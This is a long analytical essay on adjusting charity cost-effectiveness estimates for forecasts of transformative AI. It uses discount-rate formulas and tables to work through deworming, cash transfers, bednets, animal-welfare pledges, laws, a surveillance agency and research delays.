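Here g is the yearly growth in consumption, and η measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. GiveWell uses 3% for g and 1.59 for η, which makes the extra dollar worth less than half as much to someone twice as rich.

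The formula applies to *percentage* gains in income, which is how GiveWell models income gains. For gains of a fixed number of dollars, the rate is η × g and the total is about 7%, so using 4% would discount them too little. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, warn that this difference materially affects comparisons between organisations.

### Whether the rate still stands

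SoGive, a group that analyses charities, suggested a discount rate of 4.8% in 2022. It replaced the 1.4% with 2.3% to account for catastrophic risks, including nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and subtracted 0.1 percentage points because the right rate is uncertain.

GiveWell then commissioned *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (Kudymowa and Hu, 2023) from Rethink Priorities, which recommended a rate of 4.3%. Kudymowa and Hu raised expected growth to 3.3% and corrected a small error in GiveWell's calculation. They kept the 1.4% because it was roughly in line with other organisations' estimates of 0.1% to 2.3%, but they had studied it little and had low confidence in it.

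Kudymowa and Hu's more important finding was that GiveWell uses η inconsistently. It values income gains as if η were 1, but uses 1.59 to calculate the discount rate. If it used 1 for both, the 1.7% component of the rate would disappear and the rate would fall to 2.3%. Kudymowa and Hu did not say which value is right.

In January 2026 The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of that review. *Evaluation 1 (brief)* (2026) recommends moving from 4% to 4.3%, while noting enormous uncertainty about the inputs. *Evaluation 2* (2026) describes either rate as reasonable and says the difference is not worth arguing over, because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least as much. The evaluators generally accepted GiveWell's decision to add nothing for impatience but disagreed about η and about how to discount health.

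GiveWell therefore seems to have still been using 4% at the start of 2026. The worked examples keep that rate.

### Deworming

Deworming is the hardest case for a funder who expects AI soon, because children take the pills now and earn more only as adults. Its earnings gain is the slow stream already used to combine forecasts, which runs from year 8 to year 47. If r is the value of one year's gain divided by the value of the previous year's, the whole stream is worth:

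Value = r^8 × (1 − r^40) ÷ (1 − r)

At GiveWell's 4%, r is 1 ÷ 1.04. The table shows how other rates change the stream's value.

| Annual rate | Reason for using it | Change in deworming's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | η of 1 throughout | +47% |
| 4.3% | Faster growth and a corrected formula | −6% |
| 4.8% | SoGive's allowance for catastrophes | −16% |
| 5% | AI by 2059, as argued in 2022 | −19% |
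| 6% | McGugan's preferred rate | −33% |
| 7% | AI by 2040, as argued in 2022 | −45% |

The two AI rows come from the 2022 post that first proposed that GiveWell use shorter timelines. It uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and the median of 2059 from that year's AI Impacts survey. Those dates imply hazards of 3.8% and 1.9% a year. The first is 2.4 percentage points above GiveWell's 1.4%. Rounding that gap up to 3 points, to leave room for other upheavals, gives the post's total discount rate of 7%. For the later date, the post uses 5%.

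Both dates are now largely outdated. AI Impacts' later surveys found earlier medians, and the short forecast implies a hazard almost three times the one the post derived from Cotra's date.

If the reference forecasts replace those dates and AI's arrival ends the gain at once, deworming keeps 0.13 of its value under the short forecast and 0.64 under the long one, as found earlier. Ordinary discount rates of 16.7% and 6.2%, respectively, would give the same results.

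But arrival might not end the gain at once, or at all.

| What arrival does to the income gain | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ends it at once | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Ends it after 5 years | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Ends it after 15 years | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Has a 50% chance of ending it at once | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Has a 50% chance of ending it after 5 years | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The benefits of deworming depend partly on the child's health and partly on the labour market. A dewormed child may learn more at school or work longer hours as an adult, but she earns more only if someone pays for what she can do. AI could take a long time to affect her earnings if she farms her own land, but almost no time if she does clerical work for a foreign firm. A q of 50% is therefore easier to defend for a rural programme than the 100% in the top row, and it makes the result under the short forecast more than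 four times as large.

GiveWell's spreadsheet lets readers enter their own discount rate. A reader who accepts the top row need only enter 16.7% or 6.2%. For the other rows, it is easier to keep GiveWell's rate and multiply the income part of the result by the retained share.

### The 1.4% that GiveWell already takes off

The overlap between this allowance and the AI hazard is hard to estimate because nobody has published how much of the 1.4% is for AI. The 2022 post assumed that most of it was for other causes, reasoning that GiveWell would otherwise have mentioned AI. If the whole 1.4% were for AI, it would imply a 50% chance of arrival by about 2070.

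The results above include the whole 1.4% allowance in the discount rate. Removing it before applying the forecasts lowers the rate to 2.6%, and deworming then retains 0.16 of GiveWell's published value under the short forecast and 0.84 under the long one. The true value should lie between 0.13 and 0.16 for the short forecast and between 0.64 and 0.84 for the long one.

The overlap makes little difference under the short forecast. Under the long one, AI removes either a sixth or more than a third of deworming's published value, depending on the overlap. At the lower end, the long forecast gives a total discount rate of 4.8%, the same as SoGive's, although SoGive reached that rate by adding up several kinds of catastrophe.

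### If AI makes people rich

If AI leaves the labour market intact and makes everyone's income grow faster, the gain from deworming would continue but be worth less each year. With GiveWell's η of 1.59 and growth of 20% a year, a percentage gain in income loses value at about 11% a year, compared with less than 2% at today's growth. The 11% comes from the exact formula, (1 + g)^(η − 1) − 1, because the simple one is slightly off at such high growth. If 20% growth began when AI arrived and lasted, deworming would keep 42% of its value under the short forecast and 78% under the long one.

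This result depends heavily on η. If η is 1, as in the part of GiveWell's model that values income gains, an extra 10% of income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, so growth doesn't reduce the value of that gain. The inconsistency in η that Kudymowa and Hu found makes a modest difference to GiveWell's ordinary discount rate, but here explosive growth destroys either more than half of deworming's value or none of it, depending on which η is used.

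A gain of a fixed number of dollars, however, would lose value at 34% a year with an η of 1.59 and 20% growth.

A commenter on *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people* doubts that the growth would reach these beneficiaries soon, and wants to see concrete social or legal changes before assuming it will. They add that the people running these programmes have presumably already assumed fairly fast growth, so a boom thirty years from now might change their results only modestly. This second point is right for the long forecast but much less so for the short one, where growth could take off before the dewormed children start work.

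Anyone who includes this effect should keep it out of q. If they also set q at 50% because people will probably be too rich to need the money, they count the growth twice.

### Cash transfers

Cash grants do most of their good early. Suppose, for illustration, that a family gets half the benefit of a grant in the first year, by eating better and repairing the roof, and the other half evenly over the next ten years, from livestock or a small business. Using GiveWell's 4% discount rate and assuming that arrival ends the benefit immediately, the grant keeps 72% of its value under the short forecast and 93% under the long one.

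Those shares reduce deworming's advantage over cash transfers. If deworming did ten times as much good per dollar as cash before the AI discount, it would do just under twice as much under the short forecast and almost seven times as much under the long one.

Cash programmes can save lives as well as raise incomes. In 2024 GiveWell estimated that a programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households, was three or four times as cost-effective as it had previously estimated. According to GiveDirectly (2024), the new estimate reflects effects on child mortality as well as on spending and local economies. A user should separate the prevented deaths from the rest of the cash estimate and treat them as lives saved.

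### Three ways to value a life saved

An AI-designed malaria vaccine in 2033 would make later bed nets unnecessary, but it could not bring back a child who had died in 2028. The good AI outcomes that would end the benefit of an income gain therefore would not end the benefit of saving a life, although a catastrophe that killed a child who was saved would. People still disagree about how to count the years that child lives after AI arrives.

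One method counts only the years before AI arrives. Suppose a bed net saves a child who would live another 70 years without AI. If AI arrives in five years, the net gets credit for 5 of the 70 years, or 7%. If AI arrives in ten, it gets credit for 14%. Based on the full survival curves, the child can expect to live 8.2 years before AI arrives under the short forecast (12%) and 36 years under the long one (51%).

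This method assumes either that everyone dies when AI arrives or that the years afterwards are worth nothing on average. Few forecasters think it certain that everyone will die. The zero average value follows from the harsh rule described earlier, but that rule has exceptions for specific reasons, and a child's survival seems to be such a reason. Most people would want their own children to survive into a transformed economy, however strange it was.

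A more serious defence comes from people who care about the total amount of happiness, not who has it. A rich society with advanced AI might be able to support as many happy people as it chose, so one more child surviving from the 2020s might add little to the total. Someone who thinks it matters that *this* child doesn't die won't find this argument persuasive, and philosophers have not settled the question.

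If we discount only for catastrophe, q is the chance that AI's arrival kills the child, and we assume that otherwise she lives the life she would have had without AI. The table shows how many of the 70 years gained from the bed net remain after this discount.

| Chance that arrival kills her | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 25% | 78% | 88% |
| 50% | 56% | 76% |

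The forecast matters much less here than it does for deworming, and the chance of catastrophe matters more.

GiveWell's practice is close to this method, though accounts of it differ. According to the 2020 note, GiveWell does not discount deaths averted, while Kudymowa and Hu describe it as discounting health benefits by the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty. Applying 1.4% to each of the 70 years would leave 63% of their total value. The short forecast would give the same discount if AI's arrival had a 41% chance of killing everyone. This discount seems too large for lives, since the 1.4% also covers economic changes that a child would survive.

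Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, used a narrower discount rate for benefits more than 25 years away. It generally allowed 0.225% a year for extinction, based on Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance. Over a 70-year life, that leaves 92% of the benefit.

Kudymowa and Hu report that most analysts still discount health and money at the same rate, partly because of two old arguments. One is that two identical health programmes starting in different years should get equal priority, which requires discounting their costs and health benefits equally. The other is that if health were discounted less than money, a programme would look more cost-effective the longer a funder postponed it, so the funder would never start.

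They reply that both arguments require the value of health, measured in money, to stay constant over time. If people will pay more for a healthy year as they get richer, future health should be discounted at a lower rate. AI-driven growth would strengthen this reply, because it could make an extra dollar nearly worthless to someone who still very much wanted another year of life. But the evidence that the value of health rises is weak, and cheap medical care could make each year easier to provide.

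People saved now may live longer and better lives, which raises the value of saving them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates that people would live around 1,400 years on average if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The paper is about how soon to build superintelligence, not where to donate, and it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

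Bostrom calculates that someone with 40 years left would gain life expectancy from an immediate launch as long as the chance of universal death was below 97%. For a child with 70 years left, the same calculation gives 95%. Both figures assume that every survivor gets the treatment. That is a strong assumption for a village without a reliable clinic, although a young child could wait decades for the treatment to arrive.

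The size of the gain depends on how one values very long lives. If every year counts equally, 1,400 years are worth 20 times as much as 70. If each doubling of a person's total years counts equally, saving a five-year-old who lives another 1,400 years is worth about twice as much as saving one who lives another 70. A 3% yearly discount reduces the advantage to about 12%, because it gives almost no weight to anything after the first century. Bostrom also finds that discounting makes these extra centuries count for less. The argument for raising the value of a saved life therefore holds only if the treatment reaches the child and her distant years count for nearly as much as the next few.

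### Testing the three on a bednet programme

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a bed-net programme is worth 100 units when AI is ignored, with 70 from lives saved and 30 from higher adult earnings. Each child saved would live another 70 years. The earnings gain would start in year 15 and last 40 years, because nets mostly save very young children. We also assume that AI's arrival would end the earnings gain at once.

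| How the lives are valued | Units kept, short forecast | Units kept, long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only years before arrival count | 10 | 52 |
| Arrival has a 10% chance of killing the child | 66 | 83 |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of 1,400 more years | 200 | 188 |

Earnings contribute under 2 units in the short-forecast column and about 16 in the long-forecast column, so almost all the variation comes from the lives saved. Under the short forecast, the choice of method changes the result twentyfold. In the bottom row, an early arrival of AI makes the programme slightly more valuable, because a child saved now is more likely to be alive when the treatment appears.

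The middle row is the most sensible default. The top row treats a surviving child as if she had died on the day AI arrived. The bottom row depends on a chance of extreme longevity that nobody can estimate well. Even a 1% chance would add about 13 units under the short forecast, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe would subtract. People distrust some arguments for longtermism because they depend on small probabilities of huge gains in the same way. A funder who wants to count the longer lives can report them on a separate line, so that readers who disagree can leave them out.

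On the default method, AI reduces the value of a life-saving programme much less than it reduces the value of deworming. A GiveWell staff member gave a similar view when an EA Forum user asked how GiveWell's advice would change for someone who cared only about the next five years, or who discounted at roughly 10% a year. The staff member said a 10% rate would reduce the estimated earnings benefits of all four of GiveWell's top charities, which distribute nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A and encourage vaccination. The staff member did not expect the list to change, but said deworming would look worse. By the formula above, a 10% rate cuts deworming's value by two-thirds. The staff member did not address how a five-year limit would affect the value of the lives saved, which is where the three methods differ most.

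AI's arrival could also affect the nets while they are in use. If a net lasts three years, about 20% of its protection would come after AI arrives under the short forecast, and 4% under the long one. That protection would be wasted only if AI made nets unnecessary within months of arriving. If this took three years, all of the protection would be preserved.

A comment on *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggests, speculatively, that a donor who expects a well-behaved superintelligence soon might prefer much cheaper nets that last only a year, to keep people alive until it arrives. If we ignore AI and distribution costs, a one-year net is the better buy when it costs less than 33% as much as a three-year net. Under the short forecast, that threshold would rise only to 37%, even if the arrival of superintelligence immediately made every net useless. The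 donor would also have to pay for another round of nets each year until superintelligence arrived.

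## Applying the discount to pledges, laws and institutions

Campaigners might work for years to persuade a supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens, then spend very little while it keeps its promise. New laws and public agencies also take most of their funding at the start. In each case, the benefits justify the spending only if the arrangement lasts. AI could cut it short, but companies also break promises and governments repeal laws for reasons unrelated to AI.

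The calculation therefore needs two curves. The first shows how long the arrangement would make a difference if AI never arrived:

D(t) = chance the rule is in force in year t with the campaign − chance it would be in force anyway

The second is the AI survival curve. If u(t) is the good the rule does in a year when it is in force, then:

Value = sum over all years of u(t) × D(t) × (1 − q × F(t − L))

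As before, F is the chance that AI has arrived, q is the chance that arrival ends the benefit and L is the lag. D(t) falls when a government repeals the rule or would by then have adopted it without the campaign.

### How long laws and pledges last

The best evidence on laws comes from American ballot measures. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, tracked more than 800 state policies that voters had passed or rejected since 1900 by no more than 2.5 percentage points from the threshold. Measures that just passed should be similar to those that just failed, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote.

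After 100 years, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, which had passed at a later attempt. D(100) is therefore about 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years, but the gap narrows mostly in the first few decades and hardly closes after that. He estimates that passing a measure adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force, whereas charities had typically assumed about five.

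Freitas-Groff's explanation is that interest in an issue fades after the vote, and few politicians bother to repeal measures that passed or revive those that failed. Policies that were likely to attract more interest later were less persistent. Some losing campaigns do try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that towns where a land-conservation measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums. Freitas-Groff also found that when a tax or a bill in Congress fails, a weaker version often passes later, which makes the original vote matter less.

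A law can stay in force long after it has stopped doing any good. When a commenter raised this objection, Freitas-Groff replied that he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 his results seem to suggest, but that 5 to 10 was still far too low. In *Cost effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, an evaluation of an animal charity's Polish campaigns, Šimčikas credits a national ban on fur farms, for example, with only six years of impact, a figure he calls a guess. He was much less worried about Poland lifting the ban than about farms opening in other countries.

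The table shows a law's value, in years of full effect, under three assumptions about its durability. It assumes that the law takes effect at once and that its benefit ends when AI arrives.

| How long the law makes a difference without AI | Value without AI | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, then nothing | 5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Fades with a half-life of 50 years | 72 | 7.2 | 28 |
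| Forever | Unlimited | 8.2 | 46 |

Under the short forecast, a law with a permanent effect is worth only one year more than a law whose effect fades, so better evidence about durability would hardly change the result. An evaluator who assumed five years of benefit and ignored AI was close to the right value. Under the long forecast, the same evaluator undervalued the law by a factor of more than five. The 7.2 is probably a little high, because the gap between winners and losers closes faster in the early years than a smooth 50-year half-life implies.

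The evidence on corporate pledges is thinner. Freitas-Groff guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that they last less well than laws. In favour of cage-free pledges, Open Philanthropy found that the whole eggs sold by the top three retailers in Europe's largest markets were mostly cage-free. Almost all the hen-housing manufacturers it asked said they had stopped selling new cages in Europe and North America. Farmers who have replaced their cages would have to pay to bring them back, which should make these pledges harder to reverse than pledges that companies have not yet carried out. Pledges on *broilers*, chickens raised for meat, have a weaker record. Šimčikas reports that campaigners had won only a few in Poland and that no company had yet implemented one.

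### The Anima International estimate

For the cage-free campaign, Šimčikas drew three lines on a graph. The first shows the share of a company's hens that would be cage-free each year if the company met its pledge on time. It slopes gently down because companies merge, forget old promises or go back to cheaper methods in a crisis. The second shows the share if nobody had campaigned professionally in Poland, and it rises mainly because the European Union might ban cages anyway. The gap between these two lines is D(t). The third shows the chance that the pledge is still relevant, allowing for events such as human extinction, the collapse of society or cultured meat replacing farmed meat.

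He multiplied the gap by the third line for each year and added up the results to get 26 years of impact. As a rough check, he assumed a typical company would implement its pledge in 2025 and a European ban would take effect around 2055, 30 years later.

AI would affect the third line, in which Šimčikas gives pledges a 1.5% chance of becoming irrelevant in each year from 2025 to 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150 and 1% after that. The chance that a pledge is still relevant after the first 25 years is 0.985^25, or 69%. At 2.5% a year, that chance falls to 50% about twelve years later, so the median time until a pledge becomes irrelevant is about 37 years. He based these rates partly on intuition and partly on a Metaculus forecast that the number of chickens slaughtered for meat would be about the same in 2052 as today, but only 12% as high in 2122. When a reader asked how to adapt the estimate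 to short AI timelines, he agreed that raising the yearly rates would work.

Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, propose a replacement curve with a median of nine years, which they call oversimplified but better at accounting for AI. They also recommend discounting of this kind "even with something as simple as" a model of 10% a year. The two descriptions don't quite match, since a constant 10% hazard has a median of 6.6 years, while a median of nine years requires 7.4%. The difference may arise because the curve starts slowly. If the hazard stays at Šimčikas's 1.5% for three years and then jumps to 10%, the median is just over nine years. That shape would fit their view that the change will probably not be immediate, though they do not explain how the two figures are related.

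To see how much the choice matters, suppose that the gap between the first two lines is 100% when the pledge takes effect and closes by 1.9% a year. With Šimčikas's rates, this simple version reproduces his estimate of 26 years. The other rows keep the same gap and change only the chance that the pledge is still relevant. The last two add, to the risks Šimčikas already included, the chance that AI arrives and ends the pledge's effect at once.

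| Chance that the pledge is still relevant | Median | Years of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas's rates | 37 years | 26 |
| Lizka and West's median, as a constant 7.4% a year | 9 years | 10 |
| Constant 10% a year | 6.6 years | 7.5 |
| Šimčikas's rates and the short forecast | 5.3 years | 6.2 |
| Šimčikas's rates and the long forecast | 19 years | 17 |

Šimčikas estimates that future cage-free work in Poland will help 53 hens per dollar. If that figure shrinks in proportion, it falls to about 20 under Lizka and West's median and about 13 under the short forecast.

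The last two rows may count AI twice, since AI research might well produce cheap cultured meat, for instance. Dropping Šimčikas's rates gives 6.9 years under the short forecast and 24 years under the long one.

Evaluators also disagree widely about how long an intervention's impact lasts, even before accounting for AI. Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate for a cage-free campaign in Turkey is equivalent to 14.3 years of impact, including a 4% annual discount. Šimčikas would have chosen perhaps 40, because he saw no way for Turkey to go cage-free by itself. For the Middle East, the charity incubator Ambitious Impact used the equivalent of 8.8 years. If an evaluator chose a short duration as a precaution against an uncertain future, that duration may already include some allowance for AI.

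### Would a cage-free pledge outlast AI's arrival?

Lizka and West see no reason to expect McDonald's to honour a pledge on eggs in a transformed economy, so they count almost nothing after the transformation. A reader replied with six possible situations in 2050:

1. No physical humans are left, perhaps because everyone has become a digital mind.
2. Humans remain but eat completely different food, such as cultivated meat.
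3. People eat much the same food, but no longer want McDonald's.
4. The world changes radically, but McDonald's survives because people still want cheap and familiar meals.
5. AI turns out to matter about as much as the internet did.
6. Nobody has built AGI.

The pledge is irrelevant in the first three cases and could still hold in the last three. The reader did not think the first three were obviously more likely, and asked why anyone should discount the last three to zero. The reader argued that even a McDonald's that had fired all its staff would have no clear reason to drop the policy.

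West answered that a rise of about 40% in egg prices was already enough for companies to feel justified in abandoning their pledges, and that new robot managers in an upended world would have a much stronger reason to do so. If AI could run restaurants without people, it would probably also find something more profitable than cages, and possibly crueller, which would make the pledge irrelevant even if the company kept it. West added that a cage-free pledge might also be worth little in the sixth case, in which AGI does not appear, because the cause could be a nuclear war that set science back by centuries.

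Other readers gave probabilities. One put 65% on the first case (including a 50% chance that everyone dies), 15% on the second and 15% on the sixth, with low chances for the third and fourth and essentially none for the fifth. Another thought it more than 50% likely that AI's impact would be more than ten years away or not very radical. *The future will be weirder than that*, a separate EA Forum post, argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world so strange that factory farming cannot persist, with no middle ground.

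Splitting these views into an arrival date and a q shows where they differ. If the six cases were equally likely, q would be 60%, because five involve AGI and three of those end the pledge's relevance. The reader with the 65% figure puts an 85% probability on AGI arriving by 2050 and expects it to end the pledge's relevance in nearly all those cases, so q is at least 94%. *The future will be weirder than that* implies a q of 100% for AI that is truly transformative.

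Lowering q from 100% to 60% raises the pledge's impact from 6.2 to 14 years under the short forecast, and from 17 to 20 years under the long one. This dispute therefore matters much more to someone who expects AI soon. A q of 60% is also compatible with AI arriving quite early. Under the short forecast, it leaves a 59% chance that AI has not ended the pledge's relevance within ten years, close to what the second of those readers believed.

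AI's arrival could also make the pledge redundant. One commenter suggested that AI might make shoppers so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs anyway, or give donors enough money to subsidise the switch. In Šimčikas's graph, the line for a world without campaigning would then rise quickly and close the gap. He accepts that higher incomes could increase demand for animal welfare, but points out that even in wealthy countries there has probably been no progress for farmed species without dedicated campaigns, such as ducks and sheep.

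The case for a low q is stronger for a law than for a pledge, because a law's survival doesn't depend on one company. Lizka and West think that parts of American law are unusually likely to survive the transformation, though their example is harmful to animals. The US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which could keep animal farming profitable even if nobody wanted the meat. If laws like that can last, laws that help animals might too. Lizka and West think that preventing harmful rules from becoming permanent deserves more research, although they knew of no concrete opportunities to fund.

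### Delays before the first benefit

A pledge doesn't help animals on the day a company signs it. A typical Polish cage-free pledge, for example, might date from 2018 and have a deadline of 2025. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. New laws often have a phase-in period too.

The cause of the delay depends on the reform. According to *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, egg producers need months or years to convert a barn or build a new one. Slower-growing chickens can take longer, because breeders must expand the great-grandparent, grandparent and parent flocks in turn before farmers can get more of the birds. A slaughterhouse stunning machine, by contrast, can start to help as soon as someone installs it.

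A commenter who works on corporate pledges thought these contrasts were too sharp. Breeders have built up larger flocks of slower-growing birds, so expanding supply now takes more like a year or two. Converting a barn can be as quick as installing a stunning machine if the farmer does it when the hens are due for slaughter anyway. Many companies also phased in their cage-free pledges from the start. It is more accurate to enter a phase-in as benefits that rise gradually, because treating the final deadline as the first year of benefit discounts them too heavily.

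The Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives producers equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter, is among the fastest cases. Once a producer has agreed, it takes six to eight months to deliver a stunner and get it working. A commenter on Lizka and West's post assumed another year between the donation and the agreement, so the benefit starts about 1.6 years after the donation. If the stunner then works for ten years, 34% of its benefit (3.4 years) is counted with a cutoff five years after the donation, and 84% with a cutoff at ten years.

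The survival curve gives less extreme answers than either cut-off. For a benefit that starts after d years and lasts ten years, the retained share is:

(e^(−rd) − e^(−r(d + 10))) ÷ 10r

The continuous hazard rate, r, is 11.6% a year for the short forecast. If the stunner becomes useless as soon as the forecast AI arrives, a delay d of 1.58 years leaves it with 49% of its benefit under the short forecast and 87% under the long one. The table compares the stunner with two slower reforms, assuming ten years of benefit for all three so that only the delay differs.

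| Delay from donation to first benefit | Five-year cut-off | Ten-year cut-off | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years (shrimp stunner) | 34% | 84% | 49% | 87% |
| 4 years (typical corporate campaign) | 10% | 60% | 37% | 83% |
| 7 years (pledge with a distant deadline) | 0% | 30% | 26% | 78% |

The five-year cut-off makes the stunner look more than three times as good as the typical campaign, when the short forecast's full curve makes it only about a third better. With a constant hazard, each extra year of delay removes another 10.9% of the remaining value under the short forecast and 2.1% under the long one, however long the benefit then lasts. Delay is therefore a moderate cost for most reforms. (How far a funder should favour quicker work is a separate question, which also depends on what each option achieves per dollar.)

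### A disease-surveillance agency

Public institutions in poor countries combine all these difficulties. Suppose a funder is considering helping a low-income country set up an agency to detect disease outbreaks. The figures below are illustrative, and a real funder would replace each one.

1. **Cost.** The funder pays $12 million over the first three years to train staff and equip laboratories. The government pays the running costs after that.
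2. **Benefit.** The agency does nothing useful until year 4. From year 4 to year 40, each year in which it works does $2 million of good, after subtracting the running costs.
3. **Collapse.** Each year from the start, there is a 4% chance that the agency fails for good because the government stops paying or the trained staff leave.
4. **Replacement without AI.** Each year, there is a 3% chance that the government or another donor would have built a similar agency anyway.
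5. **AI.** Arrival has a 10% chance of causing an immediate catastrophe and a 40% chance of leading to an automated system that replaces the agency fifteen years later. Combining the two gives a q of 50% and an average lag of twelve years.
6. **Everything else.** The funder applies no other discount, and AI does not make the agency more useful.

The fifteen years reflect the physical part of the work. AI might spot an unusual cluster of fevers in clinic records, but somebody has to take blood samples, get them to a laboratory and act on the results. The 4% is harder to defend, because American ballot measures are a poor guide to whether a health ministry will keep paying its laboratory technicians. A funder should look instead at what happened to similar agencies in the region.

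From assumptions 3 and 4, the chance that the agency is both still working and still making a difference in year t is:

D(t) = (0.96 × 0.97)^t

That is 75% in year 4, when the agency opens, and 24% in year 20. Adding up D(t) from year 4 to year 40 gives 10.1 years of effective operation out of a possible 37. At $2 million a year, the agency is worth $20.3 million if AI never arrives. To account for AI, the funder multiplies each year's D(t) by 1 − 0.5 × F(t − 12) before adding them up. In year 20, the short forecast gives a 60% chance that AI arrived at least twelve years earlier, so the multiplier is 0.70.

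| What AI does | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | $20.3 million | $20.3 million |
| Has a 50% chance of ending the benefit, after 12 years | $17.4 million | $19.4 million |
| Ends the benefit at once | $5.6 million | $15.1 million |

On the stated assumptions, the agency's benefits cover its $12 million cost under either forecast. They fall short only if the earlier forecast is right and AI ends the benefits as soon as it arrives. In that case, there is a 29% chance that AI arrives before the agency opens and the set-up money is wasted.

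Ordinary political risk reduces the agency's value more than AI does. If the yearly chance of collapse is 10% instead of 4%, the agency is worth only $9.1 million before any AI discount. Even if AI never arrives, the agency doesn't repay its cost once the yearly chance of collapse exceeds about 7.7%. The funder should therefore check the ministry's past budgets. If they look unreliable, it might be worth paying some of the running costs for the first decade, although the funder would then have more money at risk if AI came early.

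## Applying the discount to research

The disease-surveillance agency did nothing useful until year 4. Research often takes much longer than that to help anyone, and AI can reduce its value in two ways. Suppose a funder pays for research on a new malaria drug. If AI arrives before the drug reaches clinics, it may produce one at least as good, and the money will have achieved nothing. If AI arrives later, it might have produced the same drug without the research, in which case the research only made the drug available sooner. The research is then worth the good the drug does in the years before AI would have produced it.

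### Years brought forward

Let d be the number of years until people start using the result. If AI would repeat the result as soon as it arrived, the expected gain is the sum of the survival curve from year d onwards. With a constant hazard, that is:

Expected years gained = S(d) ÷ r

r is the continuous-time hazard of AI arriving, 11.6% a year under the short forecast and 2.1% under the long one. S(d) is the chance that AI has not arrived when people start using the result. If it has not, the average remaining wait is 1 ÷ r, or 8.7 years under the short forecast and 47 under the long one. Adding up the yearly survival figures gives a slightly shorter wait because it ignores the part of a year before AI arrives.

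Under the short forecast, research that takes 3 years to reach use has a 71% chance of being used before AI arrives, so its expected benefit is 0.71 × 8.7, or about 6.1 years. Research that takes 10 years has a 31% chance and an expected benefit of about 2.7 years. Under the long forecast, the same ten-year project has an expected benefit of 38 years.

The figure of 38 assumes that nobody else would find the result before AI did, but other people are usually working on the same problem. If they would have put the result to use g years after this project did, the sum should stop at year d + g. When g is 5, the ten-year project gains 1.2 of those 5 years under the short forecast and 3.8 under the long one. The benefit under the long forecast is then about three times the benefit under the short one, instead of 14 times.

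Without the five-year limit, the gain depends heavily on the far end of the survival curve. Replacing the short forecast's constant hazard with the log-logistic curve raises the gain from 2.7 years to about 43, because that curve leaves a small chance that AI is centuries away. With the limit, the same change raises the gain only from 1.2 years to 1.5.

### Failure, trials and approval

A project that fails brings nothing forward, so the user multiplies the gain by p, the chance of success. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) report in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* that vaccine candidates often have a failure rate of about 90% or more. If p is 10%, a ten-year vaccine project gains 0.27 expected years under the short forecast.

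AI might also need time to repeat the result, especially if regulators insist on the usual trials. With a lag of L years:

Expected years gained = p × (sum of S(t − L) from t = d to t = d + g)

S stays at 100% until the lag ends, so a lag of L years has the same effect on the sum as finishing the project L years sooner. Suppose a drug needs four years in the laboratory and six in trials, and any drug that AI designed would need the same six years of trials. The trials delay both drugs equally, so only the four laboratory years reduce the project's gain. If the project succeeds and has no human rivals, it gains 5.5 years under the short forecast, compared with 2.7 without the lag.

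The extra years added by the lag count only if people are still alive to use the drug. If AI's arrival has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the estimate should include only 90% of those years.

### How long research takes to reach people

People often say that health research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three studies estimated 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process. One of them added together the results of separate studies, and allowing for the range in just one of those results gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

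Other estimates are similar. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* puts the delay between spending and better health at 15 years, and tests 10 and 20 years as alternatives. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports an average of 14 years for health research in Hong Kong, ranging from 11 years for Chinese medicine to 19 for dentistry.

Delays this long could decide whether research is worth funding. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart and circulatory disease earned 9% a year in better health, assuming a 17-year delay. The return rises to 13% with a 10-year delay and falls to 6% with a 25-year one. The short forecast's hazard reduces future benefits as much as a discount rate of 12.2% would. If AI ended the benefits on arrival, the health gains would therefore not repay the cost with a 17-year delay,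 and would barely repay it with a 10-year one. The long forecast is equivalent to a rate of only 2.2%, so the research would pass at any of the three delays. (The estimate adds another 30% a year for the wider economy, which would be enough under either forecast if AI affected those gains no more than the health gains.)

We can't tell from the total delay alone how much of the work AI could skip. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) breaks the delay into stages for seven cases. It measures the delay from when researchers had a definite treatment or policy to test until Britain began a national roll-out. The last two columns of the table apply the short forecast to some of these cases, assuming success and no human rivals.

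| Case | Years before the first human study | Total years | Years gained if AI repeats it at once | Years gained if AI can skip only the work before human studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a heart drug | 3 | 23 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
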